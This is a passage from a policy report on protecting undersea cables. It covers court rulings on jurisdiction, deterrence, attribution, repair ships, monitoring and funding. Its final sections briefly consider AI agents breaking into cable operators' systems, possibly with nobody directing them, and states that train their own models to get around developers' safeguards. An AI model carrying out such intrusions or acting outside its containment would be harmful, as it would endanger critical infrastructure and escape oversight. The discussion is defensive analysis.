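On 27 August 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the decision on jurisdiction. It held that the alleged offence took place in Finland, because the damage affected Finnish power and telecommunications, and also in the Cook Islands as the flag state. The court found that the anchor's first fall could have been an accident, which Finland could not have prosecuted. It held that events after the authorities had called and the crew had given a false answer were no longer an accident, so Article 97 did not apply. The court sent the case back to the District Court for a trial on the merits. The parties had until 26 October to ask the Supreme Court for leave to appeal.

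The *Fitburg* judges built on that ruling in November. They held that Finland had jurisdiction because the offences were intentional and the consequences appeared in Finland. According to Nuotio, they accepted that the flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, also had jurisdiction. Nuotio thinks Finland's claim should come first when the effects fall so directly on it. Both defendants dispute Finland's jurisdiction and the captain will appeal, so higher courts may still narrow the rule. Courts in other countries can also read the convention differently.

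This reasoning ties jurisdiction to intent. A coastal state can try a foreign crew for damage outside its territorial sea if the conduct was more than an accident, but it often needs a trial to establish whether it was. The *Eagle S* prosecutors chose a cautious charge that they thought they could prove, and they lost at first instance because of that caution. The Court of Appeal found a workable middle way by looking at what the crew did after the warning, which a court can establish from radio recordings and tracking data without knowing what anyone originally intended. This approach works only when somebody notices in time to warn the ship.

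### What heavier penalties can do

Several governments have responded with tougher punishments. Taiwan has raised its penalties for damaging cables and expanded enforcement and surveillance, according to ISDP (2026), a Stockholm research institute. The UK proposed heavier penalties in October 2026.

Frazier calculates an attacker's expected punishment by multiplying the punishment by the chance of being caught, which gives a way to judge such changes. Suppose that 2% of those who damage a cable on purpose serve a five-year sentence. The expected punishment is then about 36 days. Doubling the sentence raises it to about 73 days. Raising the chance of conviction to 10% instead raises it to half a year. When convictions are this rare, better evidence and wider jurisdiction do more to raise the expected punishment than longer sentences do.

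Financial liability may work better than prison against badly run ships, the most common cause of cable damage. Finland's and Estonia's grid operators, which jointly own the power cable that the *Eagle S* broke, are claiming about €105 million from three of the ship's officers: €55.3 million for repairs and €50 million for lost income. The three have left Finland, and few ship's officers could pay that much. A shipowner or insurer could, and could also require a working winch. In the *Fitburg* case, the court ordered two men to pay about €1.9 million between them, and the ship has been released.

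Harsh penalties for negligence give a crew that has dropped an anchor by mistake one more reason to keep quiet about it. The law would work best if it treated a prompt, honest report much more leniently than a false one. The Court of Appeal's distinction between the anchor's fall and the crew's later conduct is consistent with this approach.

A criminal sentence matters even less to agents of a hostile state. If they avoid arrest, they will not serve it, and their government may reward them for the damage. Exposure and the response of other governments could deter that government, and neither depends on a criminal trial.

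### Damage with no ship or crew present

Every case in the table involves a ship with a captain, a flag and a port of departure. An uncrewed undersea vehicle may have none of these. It has no crew to question or put on trial. There may also be no flag state to ask for permission or hold responsible, since the legal status of uncrewed craft is unsettled. Article 113 still covers any person under a state's jurisdiction who breaks a cable, so an operator on shore would be liable in principle, but investigators would have to find that operator first.

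Using a purpose-built machine instead of a ship's anchor could make intent easier or harder to prove, depending on whether anyone finds the machine. Anchor damage can always be explained as an accident, but recovering a machine built to damage cables, or part of one, would establish intent and might point to the manufacturer. If nobody finds anything, investigators may not even be sure that the fault was man-made, because abrasion and equipment failure also break cables.

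If an uncrewed vehicle damaged a cable, tracking broadcasts would mainly help investigators find the ship that had launched or controlled it. Uncrewed vehicles still need ships or submarines to carry them, so a crew is often involved, though further from the damage in distance and time. Fault location would work as before. Acoustic sensing along the fibres could become more valuable because it detects activity near the cable whether or not a ship is overhead, but it covers only limited stretches.

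When there is little evidence at the scene, investigators can also narrow the list of suspects by capability. Very few states can work in the deep ocean, so few could be responsible for a deliberate break there. If five times as many actors could work at those depths, investigators could more easily overlook any one of them, and the guilty one could more plausibly blame others. The spread of undersea vehicles could therefore weaken attribution even if nobody ever used one against a cable.

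An AI agent would leave a different trail because it would work through an operator's software. Investigators would study access records and the computers the agent used. As in other cyberattacks, tracing the intrusion to a machine would not identify the person controlling it. If nobody was directing the agent, the question of intent would shift to whoever built it, released it or failed to contain it. The law on cables does not address that question, because it is written for damage that somebody caused deliberately or carelessly.

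### A method said to leave no trace

In September 2026 Reuters reported that NATO allies had interrupted a Russian exercise in the Arctic that spring (MarineLink, *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise*, 2026). Two Western officials, speaking anonymously, said that Russia's deep-sea research directorate had used submersibles to simulate deploying a new technology that could disable cables "without leaving any fingerprints". They would not explain how it worked. Russia damaged no cables, and its defence ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

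The existence of the operation is well supported. Britain and Norway had announced in April that they had uncovered a covert Russian operation in Arctic waters, and Norway's defence minister, Tore Sandvik, confirmed a joint operation and said it had shown Russia that it "cannot operate covertly". The claim about the weapon's properties is not well supported, because it rests on the two officials alone. Outsiders cannot check their intelligence, and their governments gain if Moscow believes that its secret is out.

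If the claim is true, investigators would lose one source of evidence, the physical state of the cable and the seabed around it, and would have to rely more on knowing who was in the area. A method that leaves no trace on a cable does not hide the submarine that brings it there. In this case, the officials said, British, Norwegian and American forces tracked the Russian vessels, confronted them and kept them from finishing the exercise.

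The detection is encouraging but limited as evidence. Any exercises that the allies missed would not be in the news, so one reported success cannot give a detection rate. The detection also took three countries' forces working together in a region that they watch closely, which they could not do everywhere at once.

The allies' next step shows that attribution can have an effect without a trial. The two officials said British and Norwegian representatives took their findings to Moscow during the confrontation, hoping to make Russia hesitate to use the technology. For this, the evidence had to convince only Russia, which already knew the truth. Using the same evidence publicly would be much harder, because it could reveal how the allies track submarines.

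### Whether a large attack could stay deniable

Sidharth Kaushal, a naval analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), told *The Times* that to really harm the UK, an attacker would have to hit so many cables at once that "all deniability would be lost" (quoted in RUSI's *How can we protect our undersea cables from sabotage?*). If he is right, an attack large enough to do great harm would expose the attacker to retaliation, and a state could deny only smaller attacks.

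Chance alone could not explain the damage from a large attack. British cables need at most about ten repairs a year. If those faults were independent, five would occur on the same day about once in 22 million years, by the Poisson formula. Faults can share a cause, but seismographs around the world would record an earthquake, and a storm would be widely known. Many breaks in separate places, with no natural event to explain them, would look deliberate within hours.

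The Baltic cases make the argument less secure. In the *Eagle S* case, one ship broke five cables with one anchor, and prosecutors did not allege sabotage. Several breaks along a single track can therefore remain deniable, at least as to intent. The case still fits Kaushal's claim because the harm to Finland was modest, and the District Court found that the effects on energy supply and telecommunications fell short of what the Finnish offence of criminal mischief requires. Kaushal also accepted that even limited damage could cause serious disruption. For a small island with few connections, the damage a state could pass off as an accident may be enough to do great harm.

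The term "deniability" is also ambiguous. An attacker can deny that the damage was deliberate, or accept that it was deliberate but deny responsibility. Large-scale damage makes the first denial implausible, but not necessarily the second. The explosions that destroyed three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 were obviously deliberate, yet identifying those responsible took years. MarineLink reports that German prosecutors have since charged a Ukrainian who was serving in the special forces at the time of the explosions, and that Ukraine denies any role.

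Autonomous systems would help an attacker almost entirely by making it easier to deny responsibility, rather than to deny that the damage was deliberate. A dozen breaks in separate places look no more accidental when machines cause them. But if the machines can work without a ship nearby, investigators lose the vessel that would have led them to a culprit. How much this helps the attacker depends on who else could have done it. If only one or two navies can damage many deep cables at once, a large attack points strongly to one of them, particularly during a crisis with that navy's state. If ten actors could do it, the culprit would be harder to identify, and a state could also equip a proxy and blame it. The testimony on batteries, support ships and navigation suggests that few actors can yet carry out large attacks in deep water. Kaushal's argument therefore holds up well for now, but it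 would weaken as reliable vehicles spread.

It also assumes an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A state that has decided on war has little need for deniability, and neither Britain nor Germany pretended it was an accident when they cut the other side's cables in the First World War. Three US officials told Reuters that some American analysts increasingly worry that Russia might test NATO's mutual defence pact, and the Western officials thought that destroying cables could be a critical part of such a test. Doubt about who was responsible would then have to last only for the days in which allied governments were deciding how to respond, whereas the Finnish courts took 20 months just to rule that they could hear the *Eagle S* case.

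## Which investments in resilience would help

Courts and intelligence agencies may need months or years to establish who broke a cable, and governments have to decide what to spend on protection long before that. They can justify much of the spending without an answer, because a measure that limits the harm from a careless anchor often limits the harm from a saboteur too. Four questions help to compare the options:

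- Does the measure help against accidents as well as attacks?
- Does it change the chance of damage, the capacity lost, the duration of the loss or the ability to attribute it?
- What does it cost?
- How long does it take?

The question about accidents matters most, because nobody knows how likely an attack is. Suppose a measure costs $10 million a year and would save $500 million in an attack. If that is its only benefit, it is worth buying only when the yearly chance of an attack is above 2%. If it also saves $8 million a year in ordinary outages, the break-even chance falls to 0.4%. Frazier also thinks any short-term policy should deal with the common causes of breaks as well as sabotage.

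| Measure | Helps against | What it changes | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Both | Duration | Mostly officials' time | Months, or longer if the law has to change |
| Contingency plans | Both | Capacity lost to essential services | Mostly staff time | Months |
| Satellite backup | Both | Capacity lost to essential services | High for each unit of data | Months |
| Monitoring | Both near the coast, mainly attacks in deep water | Chance of damage, attribution | €20 million for one EU sensor programme, no public total for navies | 2026 to 2029 for the main British programme |
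| Burial and protection zones | Mainly accidents | Chance of damage | No general figure | Years |
| Diverse routes | Both | Capacity lost | 15–25% more than a cable on an established route | Years |
| Repair ships | Both, if crews will sail | Duration | About $150 million each | Three to five years |
| Repair equipment for other ships | Both | Duration | €60 million in EU grants | Up to three days to install, once it exists |

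### What governments can change within a year

Faster permits for cable repairs do well on all four questions. They shorten repairs regardless of what broke the cable, and they cost little. The time saved varies by country because permits are only one cause of delay.

In February 2026 the European Commission adopted a Cable Security Toolbox, a set of recommended measures, along with new funding that the EU Blue Economy Observatory's *€347 million to protect Europe’s submarine cables* (2026) summarises. The national and Commission experts who drew up the toolbox want each member state to have a single body that co-ordinates all the authorities dealing with cables, and simpler access to coastal waters for ships that lay or repair them.

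Britain already authorises repair ships in advance, but Matt Western, who chairs the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, told the House of Commons in January 2026 that responsibility for cables had been spread over at least eight departments and seven agencies. The government has since set up an oversight board where the departments meet quarterly. It discusses policy and can take problems to ministers, but it does not manage crises, so it does not give repair companies a single office to call. Industry has no seat on the board. When a committee member asked why, Baroness Lloyd, the digital economy minister, said that departments sometimes need to talk among themselves and that the government holds similar discussions with industry.

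Contingency plans are almost as cheap as permits. Baroness Lloyd told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in May 2026 that the government had asked every landing station operator for an emergency repair plan by the end of the year and had described what an adequate plan contains. Two security agencies were preparing guidance for operators, partly because some local police forces know more about these buildings than others. Officials also expected the financial sector to set out its own plans.

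Plans to prioritise essential traffic can keep essential services running despite a large loss of capacity. If a country keeps 20% of its normal capacity and its essential services need 5% of normal traffic, they can all continue, provided operators have identified that traffic in advance and agreed to carry it first. Baroness Lloyd said that operators already have the power to manage their traffic this way, and that a review of the law was considering whether the government also needs new powers.

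The same reasoning applies to satellites. They gave Tonga at most an eighth of its normal capacity, which was far too little for the whole country but could be plenty for its hospitals and banks. Someone also has to pay for a standby contract in the years when nothing breaks, and Tonga's contract collapsed over money.

### Monitoring ships and the seabed

Monitoring can allow someone to warn a ship before it causes damage, and it can preserve evidence if the damage happens anyway. The European Commission (2025) presented other officials with plans for a voluntary surveillance system in each sea basin, which would merge civilian and military data into a live picture. The plans included a hub for the Nordic and Baltic region, a network of undersea sensors, and aerial, surface and underwater drones.

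Britain's main programme is Atlantic Bastion, which combines crewed ships with uncrewed craft and sensors. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that it had 18 projects. He expected the first uncrewed gliders in 2026, a jet-powered drone in 2027 and uncrewed escort ships in 2029. A defence investment plan, which the government had not yet published, was to set out the funding.

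Carns said that guarding every kilometre of cable would be "exceptionally difficult", so the armed forces try to follow the few vessels that could do serious damage in deep water. This approach makes sense against a hostile navy, but it does little to prevent damage from fishing nets and anchors. The case for spending on Atlantic Bastion therefore depends mostly on the attacks it prevents and the other naval work it supports.

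Lord Hutton, a former defence secretary, doubted that watching and exposing Russian vessels deters them, because Carns had reported a 30% rise in Russian naval activity in the far north since the government took office. Carns answered that exposure stops Russia from acting without being blamed. The rise in activity does not show who is right, because a navy may sail more often while becoming less willing to cut cables.

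Coastal tracking of surface ships also helps against accidents, and it is the clearest use for AI. Suppose that 100,000 ships a year pass over a group of cables, that ten of them will damage one, and that a warning system catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ships. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms for nine real ones. Software that wrongly flags only 0.1% would produce about 100, so eleven in twelve alarms would still be false. That is acceptable if the response is a radio call, like the one after which the *Fitburg* raised its anchor chain, but not if the response is to board the ship.

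AI helps less under water because, as Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) argues, the laws of physics for now keep the seas far from transparent. Jensen (2026), in *China's Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance*, analysed 223 vessels and found that Chinese research ships spend an unusually large share of their time near seabed infrastructure on the high seas. This finding is a good reason for the closer allied monitoring and co-ordinated patrols that Jensen recommends, but neither it nor more tracking data reveals whether a given ship was surveying cables, doing science or both.

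Patrols also need to be able to act when they reach a suspicious vessel. Elisabeth Braw, an Atlantic Council analyst who studies hostile acts short of war, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that a patrol sent to such a vessel outside territorial waters may only be able to document what it sees. She named Taiwan as the only country willing to interrupt a cable incident in progress. Finland came close when its officials persuaded the crew of the *Eagle S* to enter territorial waters and stopped the ship there, but this depended on the crew's co-operation, which a saboteur might refuse.

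Governments and cable owners disagree about putting sensors on cables. Frazier wants the US Federal Communications Commission to grant or renew a cable's landing licence only if its operator either installs up-to-date sensors and promptly reports anything unusual, or pays a higher fee towards government tracking. Braw said that owners are not keen on sensors, and asked who would hold the data. A detailed record of activity around a cable would be useful to an attacker as well as a coast guard, so a rule requiring owners to collect it should also specify who may see it and how long it is kept.

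### Burial and protection zones

Most damage happens in shallow water, so armour and burial there prevent many ordinary faults. Frazier wants operators to bury cables deeper and further from the coast, and to explain to regulators why they do or do not use stronger armour. Burial also makes it harder to damage a cable deliberately by dragging an anchor, but it protects less against an attacker with specialised equipment.

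Owners mostly decide on armour and burial when they lay a cable, so a new standard would spread slowly. Constable and colleagues forecast that 2.4 million kilometres of cable will be in service in 2040, and that companies will have laid 1.6 million of those kilometres after 2025. A standard that took effect now would therefore cover up to two thirds of the network by 2040, including deep-water stretches that need no burial.

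Australia, New Zealand and Denmark have protection zones, where the law bans trawling, dredging and anchoring. Frazier wants the United States to create them where cables are already dense, but accepts that they work only if the government has enough ships and staff to enforce them.

Zones give owners a reason to put cables close together, which can undo part of the benefit. The hypothetical four-cable country described earlier would lose all its connections for about five seconds a year. If its cables all ran through one zone that halved ordinary faults, each would be out 1% of the time and repairs would fall by half. But if a shared accident in that zone disabled all four cables 0.01% of the time, the total outage would rise to about 53 minutes a year. The zone is a good choice only if the country has other cables elsewhere.

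Britain faces a similar choice. The Crown Estate, which manages the seabed around much of the country, is drawing up a map that reserves space for future cables. John Wrottesley, the director of the European Subsea Cables Association, acknowledged to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that this might cause some clustering, but said that without it wind farms and other development could leave cables with no way ashore. Frazier also wants minimum distances between cables, so that one anchor or net cannot break several. Governments can combine zones with minimum distances by making the zones wide or creating several, but this closes more seabed to fishing.

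### New routes

Diverse routes reduce the capacity that any one event, deliberate or not, can remove. Frazier notes that when several cables off Côte d'Ivoire failed in 2024, many internet users across Africa had worse service. When two Baltic cables broke later that year, users noticed little or nothing because their traffic had other routes. The comparison is loose, since the African incident also involved more cables, but it fits the economic models and the record of Pacific islands.

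The EU is trying to offset some of the extra cost that discourages owners from unusual routes. According to BalticWind.EU's *Commission increases submarine cable security with €347 million investment and new toolbox*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement, the €347 million divides as follows:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cable projects in 13 priority areas, in two calls for proposals in 2026 and 2027 | €267 million |
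| Equipment for emergency repairs | €60 million |
| Sensors inside cables that collect ocean and earthquake data | €20 million |

The €267 million would go further if EU grants covered only what a safer route adds to a cable's price, rather than the whole cable. Braw recalled one recent system, part-owned by Google, that cost $600 million. The ITU estimates that a safer route adds $38 million to $63 million to the cost of a $250 million cable, so the money could cover that for roughly four to seven such cables, ignoring the difference between euros and dollars. Such grants are also easier to defend, because the public pays for the part of the cable that benefits the public.

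The Commission has planned its list of priority areas in three five-year stages up to 2040, which gives an idea of the timescale. Some projects will fail, and Frazier cites an industry estimate that developers finish only about half of the cables they announce. Even a generous premium may not be enough for small and remote countries, because they have too few customers to pay for the rest of the cable. The ITU wants regional co-operation and new kinds of finance for these countries.

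### Ships, equipment and jointers

The main argument for new repair ships is that the present ones are old. Constable and colleagues estimate that 20 ships by 2040 would cost roughly $3 billion, or $150 million each. At the ITU's prices per kilometre, the new cable that companies expect to lay by 2040 would cost $48 billion to $80 billion, so the ships would add about 4 to 6% to that cost.

Owners still buy few new ships. Constable and colleagues put this down to high capital costs, an uncertain market and the economics of maintenance agreements, which lead many operators to bring in second-hand vessels. The effect of short contracts is easy to calculate. If a lender wants a loan back within *n* years at interest rate *r*, the yearly payment on a ship that costs *K* is

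$$\text{payment} = \frac{K\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Paying off a $150 million ship at 5% interest costs about $35 million a year over five years, $19 million over ten and $11 million over 25. The real difference is smaller, because a ship still has value when its first contract ends. Even so, the calculation supports Frazier's proposal that American landing licences should require at least a ten-year contract with a repair company. This requirement would cost the government almost nothing, though cable owners would lose some freedom to switch to a cheaper provider.

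Waits for repairs may not keep growing. Frazier cites industry data in which the average repair time fell from 78 days in 2022 to 32 in 2025. One good year may not last, and these data may not measure the same thing as the ICPC's, in which repairs took over 50 days to begin in 2024. They still weaken any argument for extra ships that assumes ever longer delays, but not the argument for replacing old ships.

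The British committee wants the government to own a repair ship by 2030. Sims explains in the magazine *Security Matters* that industry would lease the ship in peacetime and the government could use it in a crisis. The government agreed only to explore the options. By May 2026 it had asked industry for information and signed confidentiality agreements with the suppliers that could meet its requirements. Baroness Lloyd would not choose between buying a ship and other commercial arrangements, and promised an update later in the year. Published estimates say a ship takes three to five years to build, so one ordered in 2027 would arrive between 2030 and 2032. A second-hand ship could come sooner, but Western told the Commons that almost no spare repair capacity is for sale at short notice.

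Wrottesley doubted that a state-owned ship was the right answer. He said that industry already has enough ships for peacetime and that idle crews lose their skills. British figures support this. Carns put the country's cable breaks at about five a year. If each break occupied a ship for ten days, a ship serving only Britain would work about 14% of the time. Leasing it out would keep the crew in practice, but it couldn't help in the first days of a crisis if it were in another ocean, so the lease would have to limit how far away it could go.

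Sharing a repair ship between allies would spread the cost and keep the ship busier. Western suggested this to the Commons, and *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* argues more broadly that democracies should invest together in regional repair hubs. The partners would have to agree beforehand whose cable gets repaired first, because that is hardest to settle when several of them are under attack.

The United States pays for access to cable ships instead of owning them. Western described the program, the Cable Security Fleet, as a lease of two ships for $10 million a year. That is $5 million per ship, less than half the yearly cost of financing an average new ship over 25 years, so the payment can keep an existing ship available but would not cover the cost of replacing one. Nikolich and Gallo want the government to expand the fleet with a larger budget and to designate cables as critical infrastructure.

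As a cheaper option, the EU will pay for repair equipment that crews can fit to ordinary ships. The first call for proposals, worth €20 million, covered the Baltic, and the Commission opened a second for the Mediterranean and Atlantic in June 2026 (HaDEA's *Emergency submarine cables repair modules* (2026)). Only public bodies with an emergency role, such as coastguards and navies, may apply. They must identify at least three suitable vessels, and the port must be able to install the equipment within three days of a ship's arrival.

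This equipment is meant for emergencies that commercial companies cannot handle. It would reach an ordinary fault more slowly than an Atlantic repair ship, which has to leave port within a day. But in dangerous areas where commercial ships will not sail, a naval vessel is the better option even if it starts later. All the equipment costs €60 million, less than half the price of an average new repair ship. Whether it works as well as a purpose-built ship will be uncertain until crews have used it in bad weather.

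Any of these vessels needs jointers, and Wrottesley said he was "not particularly confident" that they would go to sea in a crisis. Braw thinks a focus on ships misses half the problem. She suggested that Britain train volunteers as jointing assistants to support the few experts, much as it trains military reservists. The committee had already recommended that the Royal Navy teach repair skills to reservists and serving personnel (Computer Weekly). Training costs much less than a ship, but assistants cannot replace experts, who take about ten years to train, though Wrottesley thought a concerted effort could shorten this. Training therefore belongs among the first measures to start, even though its benefits will take the longest to arrive.

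### Deterrence as a way to choose

Frazier judges measures mainly by how far they would put an attacker off, and sets out four ways for Congress to change an attacker's calculation:

- Raise the cost, with heavier penalties and American undersea vehicles to match those of rivals.
- Raise the odds of detection, with sensors, reporting duties and protection zones.
- Lower the odds of success, with armour, burial and distance between cables.
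- Reduce the damage, with diverse routes and quick repairs.

Written as an inequality, an attack is attractive to a calculating attacker if

$$f \times G > E + q \times S$$

where *f* is the chance of success, *G* is what the attacker gains by it, *E* is the expense, *q* is the chance of being caught and *S* is the punishment. Suppose that *f* is 0.5, *G* is 100, *E* is 10, *q* is 0.1 and *S* is 200. The expected gain is 50 and the expected cost is 30, so the attack goes ahead. Redundancy that halves the gain brings the left side down to 25 and stops it. Raising the chance of detection to above 0.2 would also stop it.

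These remedies are not equally reliable, although the inequality treats them as interchangeable. Punishment and detection deter only attackers who fear them. A state that has already decided on war may not, and a saboteur may misjudge the odds. Redundancy and quick repair limit the damage from accidents as well as from attacks that deterrence fails to prevent. Frazier's framework is therefore most useful for deciding what to add once redundancy and quick repair are in place.

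Because ships and cables take years to build, Frazier pairs these legal changes with a long-term "sea shot". The United States would build ten repair ships for itself and its allies, deploy 100 autonomous undersea drones to gather information for maintaining the network, and lay or retrofit 100,000 miles (about 160,000 kilometres) of cable. At the prices above, the ships would cost about $1.5 billion, and the cable $5 billion to $8 billion if all of it were new. Ten ships would be half of the 20 that Constable and colleagues think the world needs by 2040. They would solve a large part of the problem if they replaced old ships in the shared fleet. But if they were kept outside that fleet in a region with few cable faults, they would sit idle, much as a British ship would.

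### Who should pay

Private owners underinvest in protection because they bear only part of the losses from an outage. Suppose an outage costs a cable's owner $10 million and everyone else $90 million, and a $2 million-a-year measure would cut the yearly chance of an outage by five percentage points. The measure would save the owner only $0.5 million a year on average, so the owner sensibly declines, even though it would save society as a whole $5 million a year.

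Liam Byrne, a member of the British committee, described the problem to Wrottesley as an externality, the economists' term for a cost that falls on others. Byrne said the navy was spending heavily on ships and drones to protect private cables, while the owners did not seem to be doing their share. Wrottesley replied that owners already insure themselves, in effect, by paying to keep repair ships on standby. He said that industry is responsible for repairs in peacetime and that capacity beyond commercial need is a cost for the nation.

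That division of costs is reasonable in principle but hard to apply. When Byrne asked whether Britain was at peace, Wrottesley said it was not for him to answer. Most suspected sabotage so far has fallen between peace and war, where neither the government nor the owners have clearly agreed to pay. Leaving the owners to pay could also backfire. Braw pointed out that the operators of the power cable that the *Eagle S* broke could absorb such a loss once, but that repeated damage might put investors off laying cables. Data cables are cheaper to repair, so repeated damage is less likely to deter investment in them.

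The largest cable owners could pay much more for security. Braw said companies like Google could run their own fleets to defend their cables, but that nobody should want them to. She also worried about how much of the network American technology firms now own, because Washington might use that ownership to put pressure on Britain or another European country. Making these firms pay for security may therefore give them more say over it.

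Governments can share the cost in several ways. Frazier suggests higher landing licence fees for operators that do not adopt protective measures. These fees would reward good practice, but setting them too high would discourage new cables, which provide redundancy. *Closing Legal Loopholes that Endanger Subsea Cable Infrastructure* (Check, 2026) proposes strict liability, under which whoever breaks a cable pays for it even if no one proves fault. That would prevent accidents by giving shipowners and insurers a reason to see that anchors are maintained, but no government could count on collecting from a hostile state. Grants from general taxation best suit measures with the widest benefit, such as standby capacity for a crisis and safer routes that cost more.

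### Safeguards on AI systems

Ordinary network security is a cable operator's most direct protection against AI agents. The EU toolbox recommends that operators secure and continuously monitor the software that runs their cables, prepare for intrusions, and vet staff who have access. Monitoring should also reveal some accidental faults, so some of the spending would be useful even without an attack.

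AI developers' safeguards against misuse can limit the help available to criminals and others who depend on commercial models, but they do little against a state that trains its own. Operators' network security protects against both, so developers' safeguards can only supplement it.

Incident reporting would help governments learn how much AI contributes to attacks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Most cable outages may not count as irreversible, because staff and repair ships can usually restore service. Cable operators report intrusions under separate cybersecurity rules, often to a different authority. If the two authorities do not compare reports, a developer may never learn that an attacker used its model against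 a cable operator.

The toolbox also recommends that member states exchange information about physical and cyber incidents. If the reports recorded whether an AI agent or an uncrewed vehicle had played a part, governments would gradually gain cases from which to estimate uplift. Adding this field would take little effort, but operators could often enter only "unknown", because investigators may not be able to tell an AI agent's intrusion from a person's.
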